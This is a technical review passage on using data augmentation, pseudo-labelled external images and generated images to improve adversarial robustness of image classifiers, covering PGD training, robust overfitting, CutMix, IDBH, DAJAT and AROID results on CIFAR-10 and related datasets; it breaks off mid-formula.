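# Data augmentation for adversarial robustness: what makes added examples realistic and diverse enough to help

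## Adversarial training and its need for more data

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered or generated examples, such as a photograph flipped left to right or an image from a generator trained on the originals. Engineers routinely use it to make models more accurate on new inputs. It can also help with adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. Adversarial training, the usual way to train a robust model, needs far more data than ordinary training. Added examples can supply some of that data, but many plausible ones don't help. Researchers have studied this problem longest in image classification, but it also arises for models that forecast where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will move.

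### Small changes and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to cause a model to make a mistake. In images, the change is often too small for a person to see. Researchers limit the size of the change in advance and call this limit the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon).

Limits on the size of a perturbation commonly use one of two norms. The l∞ norm is the perturbation's largest single entry, ignoring signs, so an l∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Under an l2 budget, a large change to a few pixels leaves less room to change the others. A common l2 budget for small images is 128/255, or about 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has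 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of l2 length 1.74, more than three times that budget. Results under the two norms are not comparable.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within the budget. Ideally, a test input would count as safe only if no perturbation within the budget changed the answer. Nobody can try every perturbation, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack may lower. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case in which a network's robust accuracy fell from 71.08% under a weak 20-step attack to 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks.

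### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss small, the loss L being a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E over (x, y) [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

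Here x is an input, y its label, δ a perturbation and S the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The inner maximum represents the attack, and the outer minimum represents training. This formulation is appealing because it doesn't depend on any particular attack. If the value inside the brackets were close to zero for every input, no allowed perturbation would fool the model, however the attacker found it.

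For a neural network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which for an l∞ budget runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Hold the model's parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value.
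3. Keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and move each pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction, so that the loss rises.
4. Project back into the budget: any entry of δ above ε becomes ε, and any entry below −ε becomes −ε.
5. Repeat from the second step, K times in all.

Projected gradient descent increases the loss by descending on its negative. On small colour images, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a perturbation limit of 8, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. After the last step, the training algorithm updates the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss at the perturbed image, and the search starts again for the next batch.

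The attack is simplest on a linear classifier. Suppose the weights are w = (1, −2, 0.5), the sign of w·x decides the class, and an input of the positive class has a score of 0.3. That score is its margin, the distance from a wrong answer. With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers each coordinate that has a positive weight and raises the one that has a negative weight, so δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). This changes the score by −0.1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = −0.35, from 0.3 to −0.05, which flips the decision. PGD with a step of 0.04, started at zero, reaches the same δ in three steps. The total change in each coordinate grows from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.12, and the projection cuts the last value back to 0.1.

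In general, an l∞ attacker reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. An l2 attacker with the same ε reduces it by only ε times the length of w, or 0.1 × 2.29 = 0.23, and this input would still be classified correctly. l∞ attacks are so damaging in images because thousands of coordinates add to the sum of absolute weights, even when each weight is tiny.

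A deep network's loss has many separate peaks within the perturbation budget, and PGD might get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks were far apart but had very similar heights, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients won't do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could still exist, and later evaluations add stronger attacks for that reason. Training at this budget needs more than a single-step search, because networks trained on one-step perturbations of size 8 learned to handle those but had no robustness against PGD.

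### Two kinds of made-up example

Both augmentation and adversarial training change the training inputs, and the literature sometimes describes adversarial training as augmenting the data with adversarial examples. The two operations do different jobs. An augmented example is a training example made by transforming existing data or drawn from a generator, before any adversarial perturbation. A single training step puts them in this order:

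1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Augment: shift and crop each image at random, perhaps flip it, or bring in images from another source.
3. Attack: run PGD around each image in the batch, against the model as it stands now.
4. Update the parameters on the perturbed images, and discard the perturbations.

An engineer can prepare a million augmented examples in advance because they depend only on the data, whereas adversarial examples depend on the model's current parameters and are out of date after the next update. An adversarial example also stays within ε of its starting point and keeps that point's label, while an augmented example can lie anywhere and needs a label that is correct for it. Augmentation can be seen as choosing the points around which the model has to be stable, and the attack as testing stability around each of them. Better augmentation can make those points more useful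 to test, but it doesn't make the attack stronger.

Four terms recur in the experiments. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 images for training. A WideResNet is an image network with unusually wide layers, in which each block adds a correction to its input. The common WRN-28-10 version has 28 layers, ten times the basic width and 36 million parameters. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training whose loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a penalty on how far the prediction can shift within the budget. AutoAttack is a fixed set of strong attacks that researchers run on trained models so that their robust accuracies are comparable.

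### Why robustness takes more samples

The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that such low robust accuracy came from poor generalisation, not from a weak network or failed optimisation. Their network classified the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly even under attack. Its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training images, while its clean test accuracy was about 87%.

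Schmidt and colleagues then asked whether such a gap is avoidable in principle, and answered with a model simple enough for proofs. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x, a list of d numbers, is drawn from a Gaussian centred on yθ*, where θ* is an unknown vector of length √d, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). They proved three results in this setting.

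- For clean accuracy one sample is enough. Take a single labelled example, use yx as the weights of a linear classifier, and with high probability it errs on at most 1% of new inputs.
- For l∞ robustness a number of samples proportional to ε²√d is enough, for budgets ε between about d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. The classifier is again linear, with the average of the yx as its weights.
- No method does much better. When θ* itself comes from a standard Gaussian distribution and σ is of order d^(1/4), any learning algorithm given fewer than about ε²√d / log d samples has an expected robust error of nearly one half, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer.

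The linear rule from the worked example shows where √d comes from. Suppose every entry of θ* is +1 or −1. Averaging n samples gives weights equal to θ* plus noise of size σ/√n in each coordinate. On a new input the margin is about d, since each of the d coordinates contributes about 1. The attacker can reduce this margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n = 1, the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal, so this sum is of order dσ. Since σ is of order d^(1/4), the attacker wins once ε exceeds roughly d^(−1/4). The noise mostly cancels in the clean score but not in the sum of absolute values. Averaging more samples shrinks the noise, and the attacker's reduction of about εdσ/√n falls below the margin d when n exceeds ε²σ², which is ε²√d up to a constant.

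The lower bound holds for every algorithm because an attacker can cancel whatever a learner could infer about θ* from n samples. The attacker subtracts the best estimate of θ* from positive examples and adds it to negative ones, so a learner with only those samples cannot tell the two classes apart. This works only while every entry of the estimate is smaller than ε, which is the case when the samples are few and noisy. With more data the entries grow, and once any of them exceeds ε, the attacker can no longer cancel the full estimate.

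It is unclear how far this result applies to photographs. The theorems concern two Gaussian clouds rather than a dataset like CIFAR-10, and their constants are unspecified, so they cannot be used to calculate how many images a real classifier would need. They do show that, at a fixed perturbation budget, quadrupling the number of input dimensions roughly doubles the number of samples needed for robustness but does not increase the number needed for clean accuracy.

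The gap does not appear in every kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose entries are all exactly +1 or −1. A model can round each entry to the nearer of these values before classifying, which removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one sample is again enough for robustness. In practice, adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in almost pure black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The most direct empirical support for the gap comes from SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. When Schmidt and colleagues trained on increasingly large subsets, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

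### Robust overfitting

The shortage of data also shows within a single training run. In ordinary training, engineers run deep networks until the training error is close to zero, and test accuracy usually holds or keeps rising slowly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training behaves differently. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), cutting the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test set jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Robust accuracy on the training set kept rising throughout, so the decline was not visible in the training curve. Clean test accuracy also rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%.

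In robust overfitting, robust test accuracy falls late in training while robust training accuracy keeps rising. Rice and colleagues found this pattern on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | l∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
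| CIFAR-100 | l∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | l∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The final ImageNet figure is noisy, with a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five epochs, but the drop is far larger. Smoother learning-rate schedules produced smoother curves with a lower peak and the same decline. Larger networks reached higher robust accuracy but then overfitted too.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, keeping the parameters from when robust accuracy peaks. Using the test set to choose that point would inflate the reported accuracy, so Rice and colleagues also tried choosing it with 1,000 held-out training images. On a smaller network this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint chosen on the test set. Plain PGD training with early stopping matched the published result of TRADES, which means that much of the apparent algorithmic progress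 since 2017 was due to when people stopped training. Early stopping doesn't address the underlying cause, however. By the time it is stopped, the model has learned all it can usefully learn from 50,000 images, and it is already more robust on the training set than on the test set.

Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights and two popular image augmentation methods. Of everything they tried, only adding more data beat early stopping by a significant margin.

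### Half a million borrowed images

The extra data came from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They started from the Gaussian model and noticed that robustness largely requires predictions to be stable around inputs, which a learner can be trained for without correct labels. Suppose n₀ labelled examples are enough for reasonable clean accuracy. They proved that, in this model, a learner can train a first classifier on those examples, use it to label a large pool of new inputs, and train again on the pool. This achieves high robust accuracy without further human labels once the pool's size is within a constant factor of the number of fully labelled examples that robustness would otherwise require.

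The pool has to be relevant to the task. Carmon and colleagues also analyzed pools in which only a fraction of the new inputs are relevant and the rest are pure noise. If half the pool is irrelevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs as it would with a fully relevant pool, so the whole pool must be four times as large.

Carmon and colleagues took extra images for CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from internet search engines. It was an unusually good source because CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it. Most of the collection shows things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh category for "none of these". They kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten classes, excluding any that were too close to a CIFAR-10 test image, which gave them 500,000 new images. A classifier trained in the ordinary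 way then gave each image a pseudo-label, meaning a label assigned by a trained model instead of a person. Finally, they trained a robust network with the TRADES loss on the 50,000 original and 500,000 added images together.

Adversarial training with the added images reached 62.5% robust accuracy under the strongest attack tested, compared with 55.4% for TRADES on the original images alone. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. In a control run, non-adversarial training with the same added images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy, so extra images alone don't make a model robust.

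Carmon and colleagues also tested what kind of extra data is needed. SVHN comes with 531,000 extra human-labeled images, so they could hide those labels and measure the effect. Robust accuracy, here at a budget of 4/255, was 75.3% with the core training set alone, 86.0% with the extra images and pseudo-labels, and 86.4% with the extra images and their true labels. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the images rather than their true labels. On CIFAR-10, they varied the size and quality of the pool of added images. A fifth of the images produced about half of the gain, and a pool in which only half the images were relevant still helped noticeably. They caution that they couldn't retune the training for every pool size, so the trend with quantity is rough.

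The added images also changed the learning curves. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained the same WRN-28-10 with and without them. Robust accuracy fell soon after the learning rate dropped when the images were left out, but they report that robust overfitting "completely disappears" when the images are added. Rice and colleagues had also seen no severe overfitting with added images in a smaller network, but robust accuracy swung widely from one epoch to the next, with a best value of 59.8% and an average of 52.9% over the last five epochs. In their runs the added images helped only when combined with early stopping. Both groups found that the steady late decline went away, but their results don't clearly show that training length no longer mattered.

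By the end of 2020, Gowal and colleagues had produced a widely quoted measurement of how much external data improves robustness. They trained more than 150 robust models, varying the loss, network size, activation function and use of the added images, and averaging the model's parameters over the course of training. Their best CIFAR-10 model with the 500,000 added images had a robust accuracy of 65.87% at an l∞ budget of 8/255, and their best without them had 57.14%. Both were records at the time. (Under AutoAttack alone, the figures are 65.88% and 57.20%; the lower pair comes from combining it with another attack.)

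Most of the gap of almost nine points remains without careful tuning. With a plain WRN-28-10 and default settings, averaged over ten training runs each, Gowal and colleagues measured 58.41% with the added images and 50.80% without, and the spread between runs was about a quarter of a point. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the two recipes differed in batch size and number of updates. But half of every batch in the run with added data came from CIFAR-10, so that network was still trained on each original image about 200 times, as often as the network without added data, and it generalised much better.

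This approach is hard to repeat with other datasets. The 500,000 images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, and few datasets have a parent collection a thousand times their size. In the summer of 2020, the collection's creators at MIT and New York University took it offline, apologised, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. Research by the PhD student Abeba Birhane had revealed racist and misogynistic labels and offensive pictures in the collection, according to Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020). In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), the creators said the offensive material came from automated collection based on nouns from WordNet, a lexical database, and that the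 set was too large, and its pictures too small, for people to check by eye. Researchers no longer had an acceptable way to use this source to obtain the measured benefit of nearly nine points, which is part of why Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, turned to generated images as a replacement.

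## Cropping, cutting and mixing existing images

The easiest source of extra examples is the training set. An engineer can shift its images, cover parts of them, change their colours or combine two of them, so that the network rarely sees the same picture twice. Until 2021, these changes seemed to bring almost no benefit in adversarial training, and published results still conflict on which ones work.

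### What the transformations do

| Transformation | Effect on the pixels | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | Adds a 4-pixel border on every side, then cuts a random 32 × 32 window out of the result | None |
| Cutout | Fills a square at a random position with the dataset's mean pixel values | None |
| MixUp | Blends two whole images, with weights λ and 1 − λ | Blends the two labels with the same weights |
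| CutMix | Pastes a rectangle from one image onto another | Blends the two labels in proportion to area |
| AutoAugment | Applies combinations of basic operations, such as rotations and colour changes, that an automatic search chose for high clean accuracy | None |
| RandAugment | Applies N operations picked at random from a similar list, at a common strength M | None |

Pad-and-crop, usually with a random horizontal flip, is the default augmentation in adversarial training and the baseline for the other methods. The crop shifts an image by at most 4 pixels in each direction.

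MixUp and CutMix both produce mixed labels. If MixUp blends a cat and a truck with λ = 0.7, the result looks like a double exposure, and its label is 70% cat and 30% truck. If CutMix pastes a 16 × 16 piece of the truck over a quarter of the cat image, the label is 75% cat and 25% truck. MixUp draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. A small α mostly gives values near 0 or 1, so one image dominates, while a large α gives nearly equal blends.

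### Cutout and MixUp against early stopping

Rice and colleagues tried two augmentation methods, Cutout and MixUp, as remedies for robust overfitting. On their smaller network, robust accuracy at the end of training was 51.2% with Cutout and 50.9% with MixUp, compared with 53.1% for early stopping alone. Combining either method with early stopping barely helped. The best checkpoints reached 53.3% with Cutout and 53.7% with MixUp, at most 0.4 points above the best checkpoint without either method.

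Rice and colleagues searched over the size of the Cutout square and mixup's α, so a poor choice of settings doesn't explain the result. Weak settings didn't prevent overfitting, and strong ones made the network underfit the training data. Gowal and colleagues also concluded in 2020 that nothing beyond pad-and-crop improved robustness.

### Averaging the weights

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, reversed this conclusion by looking at what happens after the peak. MixUp's best checkpoint was clearly worse than pad-and-crop's, but with MixUp robust accuracy stayed level after the learning rate dropped, whereas with pad-and-crop it fell at once. A level curve is useful to anyone who averages the model's parameters over time. Weight averaging keeps a second copy θ′ of the parameters and updates it after every training step:

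θ′ ← τ θ′ + (1 − τ) θ

Training continues on θ, and testing uses only θ′. With τ = 0.999, the average mostly reflects the last 1,000 steps, which at a batch size of 512 is about ten passes through CIFAR-10. If the network becomes less robust over those ten passes, the average includes the worse parameters. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore expected averaging to help most when successive checkpoints stay equally robust.

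Their results on WRN-28-10 fit this well. Averaging raised pad-and-crop from 53.66% to only 54.44%. Without averaging, CutMix reached about 52.5%, slightly below pad-and-crop, but with averaging it reached 57.50%. Cutout, which still suffers from robust overfitting, gained less from averaging than CutMix. The best τ for pad-and-crop was 0.9925, a memory of little more than one pass through the data, while CutMix kept improving up to the longest memory they tried.

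Averaging can help only if the checkpoints also make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from one training run that had nearly the same robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot misclassified an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly. Averaging the predictions of several such models would cancel many of these errors. Adversarially trained networks are close to linear around each input, so averaging their parameters has a similar effect while running only one model. As a check, Rebuffi and colleagues trained two CutMix networks separately and averaged their predictions, which reached 56.35%, nearly four points above a single network.

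The improvement held across network sizes and, less evenly, across datasets. All the networks below use weight averaging.

| Dataset and network | Norm | Pad-and-crop | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | l∞ | 50.52% | 52.28% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | l∞ | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | l∞ | 57.17% | 60.07% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | l2 | 72.56% | 76.12% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | l∞ | 30.62% | 33.24% |
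| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | l∞ | 56.83% | 57.32% |

Rebuffi and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 comparison on WRN-28-10 ten times and found a spread of 0.39 points for pad-and-crop and 0.24 for CutMix, so the three-point gain is not noise. ResNet-18 gained robust accuracy but lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy, while the wide networks gained on both measures. The gain on SVHN was small, probably because its images often contain several digits and a pasted patch can add another.

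### Patches, blends and colour changes

MixUp with averaging beat pad-and-crop by only about one point. It worked best at α = 0.2, where most blends are close to one of the originals. CutMix and Cutout worked best with a large patch, 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image, which changes the picture far more. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the kind of change matters more than its size. A pasted patch leaves edges and textures intact except at its border, while blending disturbs them across the whole image. They hypothesise that augmentation for robustness has to preserve these low-level features.

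They tested this by running RandAugment with one operation at a time and comparing each result with the median over all operations. Inverting the colours scored 5 to 7 points below the median. Posterizing, which reduces the number of colour levels, scored up to 4 points below it. Solarizing, which inverts only the bright pixels, scored 2 points below it at one strength and no lower at another. Dropping these three operations raised RandAugment from 55.46% to 56.51%, and adding CutMix to the reduced set gave 58.09%. The evidence is suggestive, but removing operations that had tested poorly would probably help regardless of why they did poorly.

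The results for the automated methods differ between the two versions of this work. In the March 2021 preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues reported that AutoAugment and RandAugment raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, and they attributed the drop to both methods having been tuned for ordinary training. In the conference version, the two methods reach robust accuracies of 55.68% and 55.46%, about a point above pad-and-crop but about two points below CutMix.

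CutMix can also reduce robustness. When Rebuffi and colleagues added the 500,000 external images to the training data, CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06%, but raised that of the much larger WRN-70-16 from 65.88% to 66.56%. They attribute the loss to the small network's capacity, which was too limited to take advantage of all this data, and say the external images were more useful to it than the patched ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same small network gained from CutMix under the l2 budget, from 80.08% to 80.96%. Perhaps the l2 task leaves it more spare capacity.

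### Hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling (2023) argue in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* that transformations don't need weight averaging to improve adversarial training, as long as they are chosen for hardness and diversity.

Hardness measures how much easier an augmentation makes the attacker's job. Take a network M that was adversarially trained without augmentation, attack it on the original test images and on transformed ones, and divide:

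hardness = robust accuracy of M on the original test set / robust accuracy of M on the transformed test set

If M still classifies 50% of the original images and 40% of the rotated ones correctly under attack, the rotation has a hardness of 1.25. The measure depends on the model and doesn't assess whether the transformed images look natural, but it lets researchers put a rotation angle and a change of brightness on the same scale. Li and Spratling adjusted most of their twelve transformations to seven matching levels of hardness and trained a separate network at each level.

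Increasing hardness steadily reduced robust overfitting, but accuracy changed in roughly three phases. At low levels, clean and robust accuracy sometimes rose together, for example with mild cropping. Then clean accuracy began to fall while robust accuracy kept rising. At still higher levels both fell, even though robust overfitting continued to decrease. A few transformations, such as colour changes and sideways shifts, had irregular effects at some levels.

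Li and Spratling attribute the harm from strong transformations to the network's limited capacity. Adversarial training already forces the network's output to change slowly around each image. Strongly transformed images differ more from the originals, so the network has to fit a wider range of images under that constraint and starts to misclassify clean ones. An image misclassified without an attack also counts as wrong under attack. As the transformations get stronger, these losses eventually outweigh the gain in generalisation. The turning point varies a lot with network size, so a strength tuned on one network may be wrong for another.

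They have no single formula for diversity. Instead they held average hardness fixed and varied the augmentation in three ways:

- Type: for each image, training picks one transformation from a pool of up to ten.
- Position: Cutout's square, for instance, either moves around or stays in one place throughout training. A small square fits into a 32 × 32 image in hundreds of places, while a rotation of fixed strength can only go left or right.
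- Strength: training uses either one level of hardness or a range of levels with the same average.

Using a larger pool of transformations and letting their positions vary freely reduced overfitting and raised both clean and robust accuracy. Varying the strength raised clean accuracy for almost every transformation, but clearly improved robustness only for Cutout, cropping and rotation.

*Affinity and Diversity* (2020), from which Li and Spratling adapted their hardness metric, defines an augmentation's diversity as the final training loss of a model trained with it. That loss also rises when the images are harder to fit, so it can't separate diversity from hardness. Li and Spratling held hardness fixed, which is a better test of whether diversity itself helps.

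They used these findings to design a scheme called IDBH (Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness). It flips the image, crops it, changes its colour or shape, and erases a random region, each with its own probability. The crop, a new method called Cropshift, cuts out a region of random shape and places it anywhere in an empty frame. Cropshift's strength setting fixes the total number of rows and columns removed, whereas a pad-and-crop with a 4-pixel border might remove four rows and four columns or nothing.

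IDBH without weight averaging was more robust at the end of training than pad-and-crop with early stopping, a result earlier attempts had failed to achieve. Averaging is therefore not necessary to beat that baseline, though it still helps. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) describes a recipe with IDBH whose final and best checkpoints were equally robust. Adding weight averaging to it raised robust accuracy by about 0.7 points. That is much less than the five points CutMix gained on WRN-28-10, although averaging should work best when robustness stays level late in training. Equal robustness across checkpoints may be necessary but not sufficient for a large gain from averaging.

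### Simple and complex copies trained together

If strong transformations move images too far from the test set, one solution is to keep them but train on ordinary images alongside them. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, take this approach. They treat augmentation as training on one distribution and testing on another, and cite a known bound for that situation:

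test error ≤ error on augmented images + ½ × distance between the two distributions + λ

λ is the lowest combined error that any single network of the given kind could achieve on both distributions. A more varied training set lowers the first term by reducing overfitting, but raises the second. They argue that the distance matters more in adversarial training because attacks alter pixels. A classifier's deeper layers may represent a recoloured cat the same way as the original, but its pixel values are very different, and so are the perturbations that fool the network. λ is also larger in adversarial training because the task is harder for a network of the same size. The bound gives a reason for each effect but doesn't predict its size.

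DAJAT (Diverse Augmentation based Joint Adversarial Training) makes several copies of each image. One simple copy gets only pad-and-crop and a flip, while the other, complex copies also get AutoAugment. DAJAT attacks each copy separately, averages their TRADES losses, and adds a penalty when predictions differ between copies of the same image. The simple and complex copies go through separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals using the mean and spread of the current batch. At test time the network uses only the layers trained on simple copies. To offset the extra computation, training uses two attack steps instead of ten and raises the perturbation budget gradually.

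The separate layers are essential. With three AutoAugment copies on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 51.81% robust accuracy with separate layers and 43.57% with shared layers. Also removing the penalty from the shared-layer version reduced robust accuracy to 4.20%.

With two AutoAugment copies, DAJAT reached 51.48% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.99% clean accuracy on the same network. A strong TRADES baseline with weight averaging reached 49.67% robust and 80.41% clean accuracy with about the same computation. Training that baseline for 200 epochs instead of 110 raised its robust accuracy to 51.45%, nearly equal to DAJAT's, but its clean accuracy to only 81.99%. DAJAT's clearest benefit on CIFAR-10 is therefore in clean accuracy. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the robustness gain was much larger, at 4.5 points or more.

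Addepalli and colleagues also found that adding CutMix alone to their ResNet-18 recipe lowered robust accuracy from 50.00% to 41.57%. Accuracy recovered to 47.65% when they included some of the training changes that others had used alongside CutMix. The gains Rebuffi and colleagues measured evidently depend on the rest of the recipe as well as on the patches.

### A policy for each image

Another solution is to adjust the transformations to what the network can handle at each stage of training. In *AROID*, Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023) train a second network, the policy model, that takes each image and outputs a probability for every available flip, crop, colour or shape change, and erasure. During training, they sample transformations from these probabilities, apply them to the image, and then attack the transformed image.

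The policy model learns from a score for each transformed image x̂ made from an original x:

score = [L(attacked x̂) − L(x̂)] − λ [L₀(x̂) − L₀(x)]

L is the loss of the network in training, and L₀ is the loss of a fixed network trained on unaugmented images. The first bracket, called Vulnerability, is large when an attack on the transformed image raises L a lot. The second, called Affinity, is large when the transformation makes the image hard to recognise. λ (unrelated to the λ in MixUp or in the bound above) sets how heavily moving away from the original data is penalised. A further penalty, Diversity, applies when any transformation becomes too likely or too unlikely, which stops the policy from relying on only a few transformations.

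Operations like posterizing aren't differentiable, so the policy model learns by trial and error. It samples several augmentations for an image, scores each one, and becomes more likely to choose those that score above average. The policy changes as the network improves, so the same image can be augmented differently early and late in training.

Li and colleagues compared the main augmentations using the same training method, plain PGD training without weight averaging, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

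| Augmentation | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10, ViT-B/4 | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | Imagenette, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip and pad-and-crop | 52.26% | 46.72% | 27.98% | 66.47% |
| Cutout | 52.89% | 48.67% | 27.51% | 67.20% |
| CutMix | 53.38% | 47.24% | 27.49% | 70.20% |
| AutoAugment | 54.60% | 47.47% | 29.08% | 67.60% |
| IDBH | 55.29% | 49.63% | 29.03% | 69.93% |
| AROID | 55.91% | 51.25% | 29.75% | 71.32% |

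Each run's best checkpoint was chosen on the test set, so the absolute figures may be slightly high, but this was done for every method. AROID's lead over IDBH is modest on the wide networks and clearer on the transformers. AROID also takes far less time to tune. A search for a small CIFAR-10 network took 9 hours, compared with 412 for IDBH on the same type of processor. A policy learned in one run also works in another. Reusing a learned policy to train a new WRN-34-10 gave 55.61%, almost as good as learning the policy afresh.

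These results can't be compared directly with DAJAT's because the baselines differ. DAJAT reached 56.96% on CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10 from a baseline of 55.87%, while AROID started from 52.26%. The difference in baselines may also explain why AutoAugment raised the score by more than two points in the table above but lowered it by 1.6 points when Addepalli and colleagues used it alone on the same architecture. Their recipe already smooths the weights and shows almost no robust overfitting, so AutoAugment had little overfitting left to reduce but still made the training images less like the test images.

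The measured benefit of an augmentation also depends on the attack used to test it. Li and Spratling re-examined an earlier claim that AutoAugment greatly improves robustness, and found that its advantage over pad-and-crop shrank to half a point under AutoAttack (48.71% against 48.21%). The weaker PGD attack had missed many of the network's errors.

### One transformation or many

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) directly tests the effect of variety on a long-tailed CIFAR-10, in which some classes have far fewer images than others. When a ResNet-18 was trained with one RandAugment operation at a time, only the contrast change improved robustness. Solarizing, automatic contrast and histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values, lowered robustness clearly below the level reached without RandAugment. Yet these three still contributed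 to the improvement when they were used as part of the full set of operations.

This is hard to reconcile with Rebuffi and colleagues' finding that removing RandAugment's worst operations improves it. Solarizing is the only operation on both lists of bad ones, but they removed it together with two others, so their result doesn't show its own effect within a set. Rare classes may also benefit more from variety, since the network trains on so few original images of them.

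*Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) gives further evidence for combining transformations. It tests five augmentation methods at increasing probabilities. The newer methods improved robustness only when combined with classical operations such as flips and rotations, and some reduced it when used alone. Robustness also depended strongly on how often training applied the augmentation, which is easy to overlook when comparing methods.

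## Adding generated images to adversarial training

Crops, patches and colour changes all start from one or two training images, so the result stays close to them. A generative model learns what the training images have in common and can produce pictures that aren't variants of any single one. In 2021 Gowal and colleagues trained robust CIFAR-10 networks on generated images and matched the robust accuracy that others had reached only with the withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. Before then, few researchers expected generated images to help a classifier, because generators tended to produce too little variety and ordinary classifiers trained on their output were less accurate than those trained on the real images.

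### Generate, label and mix

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a generator on the original training images, and train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the same images.
2. Draw a large number of images from the generator, and let the classifier give each one a pseudo-label.
3. Train a new network adversarially on batches that mix original and generated images.

The generator that gave the best results was a Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Model (DDPM). A diffusion model learns to remove a little noise from a noisy image, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and repeating that step until an image is left. This DDPM was unconditional, meaning that users couldn't choose which class of image it generated, so a separate classifier labelled the images. The classifier, a WRN-28-10 with 95.68% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, didn't have to be robust because it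 labelled each image before any attack. Gowal and colleagues generated images until they had 100,000 for each of the ten classes, a million in total, and stored them before training began.

The training objective is the one from Mądry and colleagues with a second term for the generated images:

min over θ of
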